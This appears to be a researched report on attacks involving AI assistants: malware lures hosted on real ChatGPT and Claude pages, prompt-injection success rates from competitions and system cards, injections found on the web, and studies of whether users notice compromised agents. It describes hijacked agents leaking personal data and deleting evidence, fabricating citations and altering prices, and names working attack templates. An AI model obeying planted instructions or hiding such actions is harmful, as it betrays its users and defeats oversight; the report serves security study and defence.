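The simplest lure is an email. In a June 2026 report, Microsoft described 4,500 emails that it detected on 5 May, almost all sent to people in South Africa. The emails showed ChatGPT as the sender and warned that the recipient's paid subscription would end unless they updated their payment method within seven days. A button led to a page that asked for a name, address and card details. The link passed through several legitimate services, which helped it get past email filters. The broader campaign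 sent up to 100,000 emails in a single day to Switzerland, Austria and South Africa. Microsoft doesn't say how many people entered a card number.

In April, attackers in another campaign told people at more than 2,000 organisations that their Claude accounts had broken Anthropic's rules. They attached a form with instructions to copy an appeal number and follow a link. The link led to a security check and then to a page with an access code. The last page was offline when Microsoft examined it, but the company believes it was a fake Microsoft sign-in that captured the victim's login.

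Criminals also imitate new products. On 24 April 2026, within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone set up a GitHub page offering a fake installer. The page had DeepSeek's logo, real test scores, and a file meant to help AI search tools find it. Microsoft recorded the first download about four hours later. DeepSeek had no official V4 page on GitHub, so on 28 April a search there for an installer returned only the fake. Microsoft found the same malicious program under names that imitated GPT-5.5, Claude Code and several other products, which suggests that the criminals switch to whichever brand is popular.

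A careful person can catch these lures by checking the sender, the web address or the owner of the GitHub page, but these checks fail when the lure is on the AI company's own site.

### ClickFix, step by step

ClickFix is a trick in which a fake verification check or repair guide persuades people to paste a harmful line of text, called a command, into a program such as Terminal on a Mac and run it. The command can download and start other software. In *ClickFix Won't Die. Neither Will Matanbuchus*, Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, calls the trick one of the most common ways into a system in 2025. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, expected it to remain so throughout 2026.

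AI companies let users publish pages on their sites, and those pages are good places to host the fake guide, though the trick also works without an AI brand. The table shows the steps of a typical attack of this kind.

| Step | What the victim does | Usual warning sign | Why it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or advert | Looks for an app or a repair and clicks a top result | An unexpected message from a stranger | The victim started the search |
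| Genuine AI site | Opens a page on the ChatGPT, Grok or Claude site | A misspelled address or a security warning from the browser | The site is real |
| Fake guide or check | Reads a few tidy steps | Clumsy wording or an odd request | It resembles ordinary technical help |
| Command | Pastes one line and presses Return | A warning about a downloaded app | A Mac's check on downloaded apps doesn't inspect pasted commands |
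| Malware | Enters a password, then carries on | A program that visibly misbehaves | The theft runs in the background |

One such attack had two warning signs, so Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* slightly overstates the case when it says there were "no red flags". The command hid its web address in a string of meaningless characters, and the password request lacked the Mac's usual branding. Someone who knew what to look for could have stopped at either point, but a person following a guide to an unfamiliar task probably wouldn't.

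Zorz (2026), in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT*, writes that no legitimate website, security check or repair asks people to paste a command into their computer. This rule works for checks that claim to test whether the visitor is human, but it is too broad for installation guides, since command-line installs are common among developer tools, as TechRepublic's *Mac Users Warned Over Fake Claude Install Instructions* points out. The security company Push Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*, argues that AI tools have made such installs seem normal to people who can't tell a safe command from a harmful one.

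### Shared conversations

ChatGPT, Grok and Claude let users publish conversations at public links. An attacker can create a conversation that ends in a harmful command, publish it and get a search engine to show it to people who search for a matching question.

Huntress investigated one such case on 5 December 2025. A Mac user had searched Google for a way to clear disk space, and two results near the top led to conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok sites. Both conversations gave numbered steps and assured the reader that the cleanup was safe. The user ran the command from the ChatGPT conversation, which installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. Huntress found similar results when it searched for several variations of the question. Its account describes one victim and does not say how many people were affected in total.

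Huntress attributed the high ranking to manipulation of search results. The Eclectic Light Company repeated the search about six days later and found the ChatGPT conversation at the top of Google's sponsored results (*How online search and AI can install malware*, 2025). Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also attributes the traffic to adverts. The difference matters for responsibility because a search engine can check who paid for an advert.

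By May 2026, attackers were publishing whole fake pages on ChatGPT's site. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign that Push Security disclosed on 29 May. The attackers used ChatGPT's ability to display code to make a shared page that imitated a notice about heavy traffic and urged visitors to download a desktop app from the attackers' site. They used a sharing feature open to anyone, without breaking into OpenAI's systems.

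In mid-July 2026, Huntress investigated a similar attack through Claude. The victim searched Google for how to install Claude Code on a Mac, clicked an advert above Anthropic's result and reached a shared conversation on Claude's real site. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* explains that the attacker had chosen the display name Apple Support, so Anthropic's safety banner read, "This is a copy of a chat between Claude and Apple Support."

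The guide's single command installed MacSync, which steals data and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. It repeatedly asked for the Mac's password until the victim entered the right one. It could also replace certain cryptocurrency apps with copies that asked for the wallet's recovery phrase. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* explains that this last theft is the worst because whoever has the recovery phrase controls the wallet, and the phrase can't be changed like a stolen password.

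### The Claude artifact

An artifact is a document or small web page that Claude creates and a user can publish. On 21 and 22 July 2026, people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app saw an advert that led to an artifact on Claude's real site. The artifact imitated Anthropic's download page, but its download button sent visitors to the attackers' own site, which supplied a file named after the app. Like ClickFix attacks, this one relied on victims trusting the site's address, but they opened a downloaded program instead of pasting a command.

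The file installed SectopRAT, which steals saved passwords, card details and files. According to IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026), the attack compromised at least 29 organisations in those two days, and the page had more than 7,100 views before Anthropic removed it on 22 July.

Those two numbers can't be used to calculate an infection rate, because views include repeat visits and people who left without downloading anything, and the 29 are only the organisations where Huntress detected the attack. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* says there may have been other victims Huntress couldn't see. Home users are especially likely to be missing from this count.

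### "Plus 5.6"

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and can share with others. In September 2026, attackers made one called "Plus 5.6". Keverenge (2026) says in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that the attackers chose the name to sound like an official model. Some victims reached it by searching Google for ChatGPT and clicking a sponsored result.

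The custom GPT answered every message by saying that ChatGPT had limited availability and offering a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a page on Google Sites, a free website builder, that imitated a security check from the internet company Cloudflare. The page told visitors to prove they were human by pasting a command into Windows. The command installed a program that let the attackers view the screen, search files and use the camera and microphone. The program used genuine Canon software to run, so the computer was more likely to treat it as legitimate.

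*Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) reports at least 40 infections from the campaign. But Huntress, as quoted by Zorz, said it had responded to at least 40 incidents that came from the Google Sites address and confirmed that two of them started with a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the fake check by another route, or the evidence of how they got there may be gone. The total therefore measures the fake check's reach, and only two of the incidents are firm evidence that the custom GPT worked as bait.

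A careful visitor could also have noticed that the harmful instructions were on a Google page and not on ChatGPT's site, a clue that the shared conversations didn't offer. But by then, what looked like ChatGPT had told the visitor to expect a different address.

### What platforms did about the lures

AI companies have mostly relied on labels and on removing pages after someone reports them. Anthropic labels every public artifact "Content is user-generated and unverified." TechRadar reports that Anthropic added this label after earlier abuse. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* says that Anthropic does not otherwise vet what artifacts contain. The label may have deterred some people, but it didn't prevent the July infections. Visitors who believe they have reached Anthropic's download page have little reason to read it.

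The banner on the shared conversation was worse than no label, because it showed the attacker's invented name as a participant in the chat. Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* reports that its researchers opened a Claude account with only an email address and named it Apple Support without being blocked.

Platforms can remove these lures quickly. Anthropic took the artifact down on the second day of the campaign, and OpenAI had removed "Plus 5.6" by 25 September, after Huntress reported it. Huntress says such lures often last only hours or days. But the fake DeepSeek installer was first downloaded within about four hours, and it was still at the top of some search results after four days. GitHub removed it after Microsoft reported it.

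Attackers can also put up a replacement page more easily than a platform can find it. Two days after OpenAI removed "Plus 5.6", researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign. It was still online when Zorz checked on 29 September, though it no longer led to the fake check. Removing a page leaves the rest of the attack in place. The site that supplied the fake Claude app was still causing incidents in August, weeks after Anthropic deleted the artifact.

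The companies can reasonably object to having to inspect every page before it goes public. People use sharing for harmless demonstrations and notes, and an inspection could easily miss a lure. The "Plus 5.6" lure placed only a false notice and a link on OpenAI's site, with no malware there. Attackers can also hide the harmful part from automated checks. Microsoft (2026) described fake sites in August that showed their ClickFix instructions mainly to visitors who appeared to be using a real Mac.

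That case is much weaker when the deception is in the name. A platform can question a free account called Apple Support, or a custom GPT named like one of its own models, without analysing any malware. It could hold such names for review and stop its own banners from repeating names it hasn't checked. A company that lets strangers publish under its real address should do more to protect users than post a disclaimer. It could also put user-made pages at an address clearly separate from its official downloads. Attackers would adapt, but they could no longer use the real address, which people have learned to look for.

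Search companies share the responsibility, since they sold the adverts. When 404 Media asked about a malicious advert aimed at people looking for Claude plugins, Google said it had removed the advert and suspended the account. Google had listed the advertiser as verified, which requires legal documents showing a name and location. Those documents don't show whether the advertiser has any connection with the product advertised. In the July attacks, the adverts led to Claude's real site, so checking only the address would have found nothing wrong. Google and Microsoft could also ask whether the buyer has permission to advertise a download in Anthropic's name.

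## How often assistants are hijacked and how often attacks occur

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations, which show only that an attack can work. A user's risk also depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Researchers have measured success rates in some detail under test conditions, but they know much less about how often attackers try, and even less about what users lose.

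### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. For example, five successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 0.5%.

The same model can have several attack success rates, depending on the test conditions. In the security company Gray Swan's public competition, described above, 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When the organisers tried the same model with attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% succeeded. On a Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. All three figures are rates per attempt, but the competition's includes the weak attacks that the other two mostly leave out.

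Testers also decide how much the attacker knows. An attacker who has seen the user's request can write text that fits it, and one who sees the assistant's refusals can revise the attack. In the experiment where a model rewrote its emails after each failure, attacks eventually succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. A scenario counted as a success if any attempt worked, so this figure is not comparable to a success rate per attempt.

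Requiring the attack to stay hidden lowers the success rate. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts also met the conditions on the model's reply, which nearly always included concealment. The higher number is the better measure of how often an assistant might send off a user's bank statement, since the statement has been sent whether or not the assistant mentions it.

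### The Gray Swan competition

The competition is the largest public test of indirect prompt injection that required attackers to conceal their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times.

In 18 of the scenarios, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance, healthcare and home automation. In another 15 it worked on software, and in the remaining eight it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Entrants could insert text in one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as a product review, a comment in a file or an advert beside a web page. The organisers excluded four scenarios from a trial round from the final rates, so the models' scores are based on at most 37 scenarios.

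Every model failed at least some of the time. The table compares the most and least resistant.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Rate when using tools | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Rate when operating a screen | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

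Opus 4.5's attack success rate was only 0.5%, but the roughly 60 successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. If a user's assistant does the same few jobs every day, the average may matter less than whether anyone has found a working attack on those jobs.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Entrants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the 13 models. Dividing by only the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone quoting one should state its denominator.

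More capable models weren't reliably safer. The researchers compared the attack success rate for each model with its score on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. A company's training methods seem to affect a model's safety more than its capability does.

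Some attacks worked on many models. One entrant found a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and with minimal changes the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, forged reasoning, the technique Ye and colleagues tested, had the highest success rate, at 4.3%.

The researchers took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A criminal who finds an attack that works on the most resistant model may therefore be able to use it on most of the others, while attacks developed on a weak model are much less useful against a strong one.

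Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best, so the ranking deserves some scrutiny. The organisers hid the models' names from entrants, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain the result. However, the models' settings varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out their reasoning before answering, while most models did not. In the reruns, reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2, with 30% of attacks succeeding when it reasoned and 35% when it didn't.

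### An upper bound on what

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, partly because entrants knew far more about the agent's task than a stranger usually would. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any filters they had placed around their models, and those filters would have stopped some of the attacks.

In a single turn, the agent reads the planted text and completes its response, perhaps after calling several tools, so the attacker can't reply to a refusal. The competition's results therefore set no upper bound on the success rate of attacks that develop over many messages, like the scams in which a supposed relative asks for gradually larger sums.

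Even within one turn, a skilled attacker can exceed the published rates, so they are not a true upper bound. The rates average over beginners and experts, and a small number of entrants disproportionately influenced the results. Someone who sends only proven attacks can succeed far more often, as the reruns against Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. It is safer to read the rates as the success per attempt of a mixed group of unusually well-informed attackers.

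The rates also apply only to items that contain attacks, not to every email or web page an assistant reads. The researchers point out that an agent may process thousands of outside items a day, so even a low rate can matter. But if an assistant reads 1,000 emails and two contain attacks, a 0.5% rate implies 0.01 expected hijackings, not five.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker whose first email fails can usually send another. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

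The table shows this formula's results for the lowest and highest rates from the competition and for Opus 4.5's 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark. It also compares the Opus 4.5 result with what testers measured.

| Attempts | Formula at 0.5% | Formula at 8.5% | Formula at 4.7% | Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% | 99.2% | 63% |

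If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with eight at 8.5%. A lower rate therefore helps even though a persistent attacker may still succeed, because the attacker has to send more messages, each of which the user or a filter might notice.

By the hundredth attempt, the measured attack success rate for Opus 4.5 is far below the formula's prediction, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of all scenarios were impossible to attack and each attempt in the other half succeeded 10% of the time, the average rate would be 5%. From that average, the formula would predict success in 99.4% of scenarios after 100 attempts, but the true figure would be about 50%. When success rates vary between scenarios, applying the formula to their average always overestimates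 success after more than one attempt.

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied so much between two settings that an average would be misleading. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would make at least one success nearly certain well before the 200th attempt.

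Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker can learn from each refusal, and can practise out of the victim's sight by opening an account with the same assistant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. A criminal could discard 199 failed drafts and send the user only the one that worked. Treating that email as a 0.5% risk would badly understate the danger. However, the reruns used the same conversation as the original attack, whereas a stranger's mailbox would differ from the criminal's test account.

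If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 50, whether or not the outcomes are related. But many of the recipients may use the same assistant, so the email could hijack hundreds of assistants or none. An employer that gives everyone the same product should therefore plan for many failures at once, not just for the average.

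### Newer models

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their makers' newest models. AI companies publish newer results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models, and these results have generally improved.

On Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.6% and 2.8%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Opus 5's result would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt. Opus 4.5 scored 33.6% after ten attempts, but that test may have used different attacks, so comparing its result with Opus 5's 2.0% could exaggerate the improvement.

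Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no attack succeeded. This is a strong result, but it does not show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users meet, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. They are not a random sample, since real attackers can look for whatever the testers missed. The test also used Anthropic's own software, and another company could connect the same model to a browser with weaker protections.

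A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it scored between two earlier models on tests of coding and computer use.

Even a precise percentage can be hard to interpret. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the same system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a 0.41% success rate against Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, and a 2.09% success rate against Opus 4.8. The 0.41% could be the share of individual attempts that worked, in which case the formula gives an attacker a 56% chance of at least one success in 200. It could also be the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, which would mean the model is very hard to break.

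OpenAI reports robustness scores, where a higher score means a safer model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives two scores from OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% against direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 97.13% against indirect injection, so the failure rates were 0.01% and 2.87%. The indirect injection rate matters more for someone whose assistant reads mail.

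The AI security company PromptArmor has published a test of Google's Gemini 4 on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only one known to have produced any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in showing that models fail, but its statement implies that the model withstood every other benchmark it knew of, which would be a considerable improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

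| Model | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Failures implied by OpenAI's score for indirect injection |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Some successes | Attacks on long office tasks in PromptArmor's benchmark |

The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol are almost the same, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the models are equally safe. Fable 5's test allows an attacker 15 attempts. Only the two Claude results can be compared directly. A fair ranking across companies would require testing every model with the same attacks, number of attempts and filters. Gray Swan plans further competitions with new scenarios and models, which would help.

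Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since released newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) six days later. The older models' scores shouldn't be applied to the new ones, because a single release can change them substantially. The success rate of the rerun attacks fell from 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

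### Injections on the public web

A success rate doesn't measure how many attacks exist. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injection attacks in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

Much of what the first searches found was harmless text in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles, which quote injections to explain them. A search that skipped the review would have counted these quotations as attacks.

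Malicious cases of prompt injection rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, mostly describes individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some pages contained a command for the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought such a simple command was unlikely to work and didn't find site owners using the more advanced methods from recent research.

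The 32% increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 100 cases to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. It also covers only three months, so it could reflect a burst of pranks or the start of a lasting trend. The finding that most cases were unsophisticated is more informative for users, since current models are good at ignoring crude commands.

The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

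Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026, last revised in November). They confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. Site owners had also hidden many of the rest from human readers.

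Most of the cases followed a few templates, as Forcepoint's did, which could mean either organised attackers or site owners copying a ready-made text. Many of the instructions in the academic study were not meant to harm the assistant's user. Some told AI systems not to use a site's content, while others were meant to detect bots, improve a reputation or disrupt whatever system read the page. The targets included web crawlers, search systems, customer-support agents and software that screens job applicants, so only some of the 15,300 instructions were aimed at systems working for an ordinary user.

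Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed injected instructions, in 5,200 experiments with 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was lower when the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell comments and metadata from the main text. The way a browser or assistant prepares a page can therefore affect a user's risk, even with the same model.

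Taken together, the two results imply that a small model that opened addresses at random and followed 8% of the injections it encountered would follow one about every 1.3 million addresses. This is only an illustration, because people don't browse at random. They search for airlines, software and bargains, and criminals will place attacks where people are likely to look, so one injection on a busy shopping page could reach more assistants than thousands on pages few people visit.

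Both searches also had large gaps. Google left social media for a separate study, although it had seen injections there and anyone can post on such sites. A search for known patterns will tend to miss a false permission written in ordinary business language, like those in the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested. A site can also show hostile text only to certain visitors, which may not include an archive's crawler. Above all, a search of the public web doesn't cover private email, shared documents or calendar invitations, which could contain attacks even if every web page were clean.

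The evidence about those private channels comes from companies that inspect their customers' traffic. Microsoft found recommendation-poisoning links this way, and Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions. Neither company gave the share of all emails that contained an attack, so it is impossible to estimate even roughly how often an ordinary user will receive one.

### What loss figures count

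Most statistics on AI and fraud measure crimes committed with AI's help rather than attacks on AI assistants. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for example, compiles yearly totals from complaints that victims file. Fraud counts as AI-related when AI plays a part in the crime, typically because a criminal has used it to clone a relative's voice, make a fake video or write a convincing message. The victim may never have used an AI assistant, so the total losses don't show how much people lose when someone hijacks their assistant.

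The same complaints also leave out many losses that involve an assistant. Someone whose assistant sent a bank statement to a stranger may never learn of it, and so never report it. Someone who notices a strange payment will probably report card fraud or a stolen account, since that is all the bank's records show. A person who installed malware from a shared Claude conversation might describe it as a virus or a fake download. The number of attacks on assistants' users could therefore be higher or lower than an FBI total for AI-related fraud.

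Figures for businesses need similar care. Cross cites IBM for an average cost of $5.89 million per breach caused by prompt injection, right after describing EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw with no known victims. Even if the average is right, it doesn't measure how likely a breach is. It is also a poor guide to what a private person would lose, because a company's costs can include investigators, lawyers and lost business.

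Confirmed cases give only a minimum, which is low for hijacked assistants. The largest loss described so far, from the wallet managed for Grok, is poorly documented and wasn't an ordinary user's. Campaigns that used AI brands as bait have more confirmed victims, including the organisations that installed the fake Claude app, but the number of infected organisations doesn't show how much money was lost.

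To measure losses from hijacked assistants properly, investigators would have to connect a payment or a stolen account with the text the assistant read beforehand. The bank has the payment record, but the text is in logs that the AI company may hold and the victim has probably never opened.

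## How well people notice and resist

An attack that manipulates an assistant can still fail if the user notices something is wrong. Researchers have studied how often users notice by having people interact with compromised agents, faulty agents and chatbots with hidden objectives, and recording what they noticed, believed or disclosed.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people notice agent-mediated deception. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform where participants did realistic work with an agent that the researchers had compromised. The 329 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned €9 an hour. The researchers excluded 26 for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving nonsensical answers, which left 303.

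Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. In one task, the participant played a manager choosing the best job candidate, and one CV contained hidden instructions for the agent to exaggerate that candidate's qualifications. In another, the agent scored a patient's depression questionnaire, and hidden text made it report a dangerously high score. Other attacks led the agent to recommend a malicious software package or to include information about a user's heart surgery in a flight booking. People with relevant backgrounds did the medical task and the two coding tasks.

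The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs with that model, so almost every participant received a manipulated result. The study measured how people respond once their assistant has failed, not how often assistants fail.

The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security. A questionnaire asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants counted as identifying the attack only if they also correctly described how it worked. Each person saw one of three kinds of warning.

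| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something | Identified the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning with every reply | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| Interrupting alert | A dialog that stopped the work after suspicious output until the person acknowledged it | 25.0% | 17.2% |

### What the percentages count

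The 8.6% figure is the share of tasks in which people in the static disclaimer group noticed an attack, but the paper's abstract presents it as a share of participants. The results table lists 183 people and 549 tasks for that group, so 8.6% corresponds to 47 tasks. Across the whole study, 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed something in at least one task. The 2.7% figure also applies only to the static disclaimer group, although the paper's conclusion gives it for all users.

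Li and colleagues describe random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, and they don't explain the difference. The analysis evidently used the second set, which gives exactly the 14.1% of attacks that they report participants noticed overall. The first set would give 17.8%. An even random draw would almost never produce groups as unequal as those in the table. If the researchers recruited some of the static-disclaimer group separately, its members may have differed from the others in more than the warning they saw.

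Counting "unsure" as noticing makes people look more alert than they were. Every task also contained an attack, so there is no baseline for how often participants would have reported something odd about an honest agent. If they did so in 5% of honest tasks, more than half of the 8.6% could be false alarms. False alarms are less likely to inflate the rate for identifying the attack, since a person is unlikely to guess the mechanism by chance.

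The questionnaire may also have raised the rates by alerting participants to the attacks. In the sample questionnaire that the researchers published, participants are first asked whether they noticed anything unusual, and a later question reveals the attack and asks how severe it is. Someone answering about a second or third task may therefore have known that the first one contained an attack.

That order also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues infer that people know when a task is risky and still don't act more safely. But if participants gave their ratings after learning of the attack, as in the sample, the ratings measure how serious it seemed once explained, not what participants thought during the task.

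Other features of the study probably lowered the rates. The CVs, bookings and emails were not the participants' own, and people paid to finish a task have little reason to investigate it. It is hard to say which influences were stronger. Either way, most participants in most tasks accepted a manipulated result without reporting anything odd.

### Which warnings helped

Participants who saw the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert noticed far more attacks than those who saw only the static disclaimer. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, though the unexplained group sizes leave some doubt about its cause. Only 24% of the static-disclaimer group confirmed seeing the disclaimer.

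The evidence that an alert works better than a reminder is weaker. The two rates correspond to 45 and 36 of 180 tasks. A simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.26, meaning that if the two warnings were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. The alert may also have prompted some of the "yes" answers itself, because people had just dismissed a dialog about suspicious output.

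How much the alert helped varied greatly by task.

| Task | What the agent did | Noticed with static disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Used a German spelling of "University" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Stopped searching and made up its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel comparison | Added $10 to a rival company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the messages | 9.3% | 15% |

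Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard each deception is to check. Anyone who rereads the letter can see an odd spelling, and anyone who looks up a made-up citation can find that it is fake. But a traveller would have to get the price from the rival company to discover the false fare, and the email agent had deleted the evidence. The explanation makes sense, but the alert figures seem to come from only about 20 people per task, so 40% and 15% would be eight people and three.

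Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw a reminder or an alert and still missed the attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They took the warning as evidence of a well-protected system rather than a reason to check the answer.

The alert would probably work less well in a real product. The researchers knew where the attacks were, but a product would have to detect them, and the detectors described earlier miss many attacks written in ordinary business language. A product would also interrupt people over harmless output, and after a few weeks of false alarms, they might dismiss the dialog as automatically as they approve routine requests. The experiment lasted 40 minutes, which is too short to measure this effect.

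### Checking without finding the fault

People often say they check an assistant's work, and many do, but choosing a check that could reveal the problem is harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who could program in Python. The study had no attacker, but it resembled a concealed attack because the agent delivered work that looked finished and contained a hidden fault.

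Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, an error that the test didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

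Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced where the other attempts failed:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the required test.
- In 40, the check concerned something specific to the task and not just whether the code ran.
- In 35, it produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, the participant understood that evidence.
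- In 26, the participant then fixed the defect. Two more fixes came by other routes, one of them from simply reading the code.

In one task, the code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would produce a nonzero balance. Participants often asked the agent to check its own code instead of devising such a test. That check would be even less reliable if an attacker controlled the agent.

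Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They then saw which of their solutions had failed, but their confidence matched their results no better in the second round.

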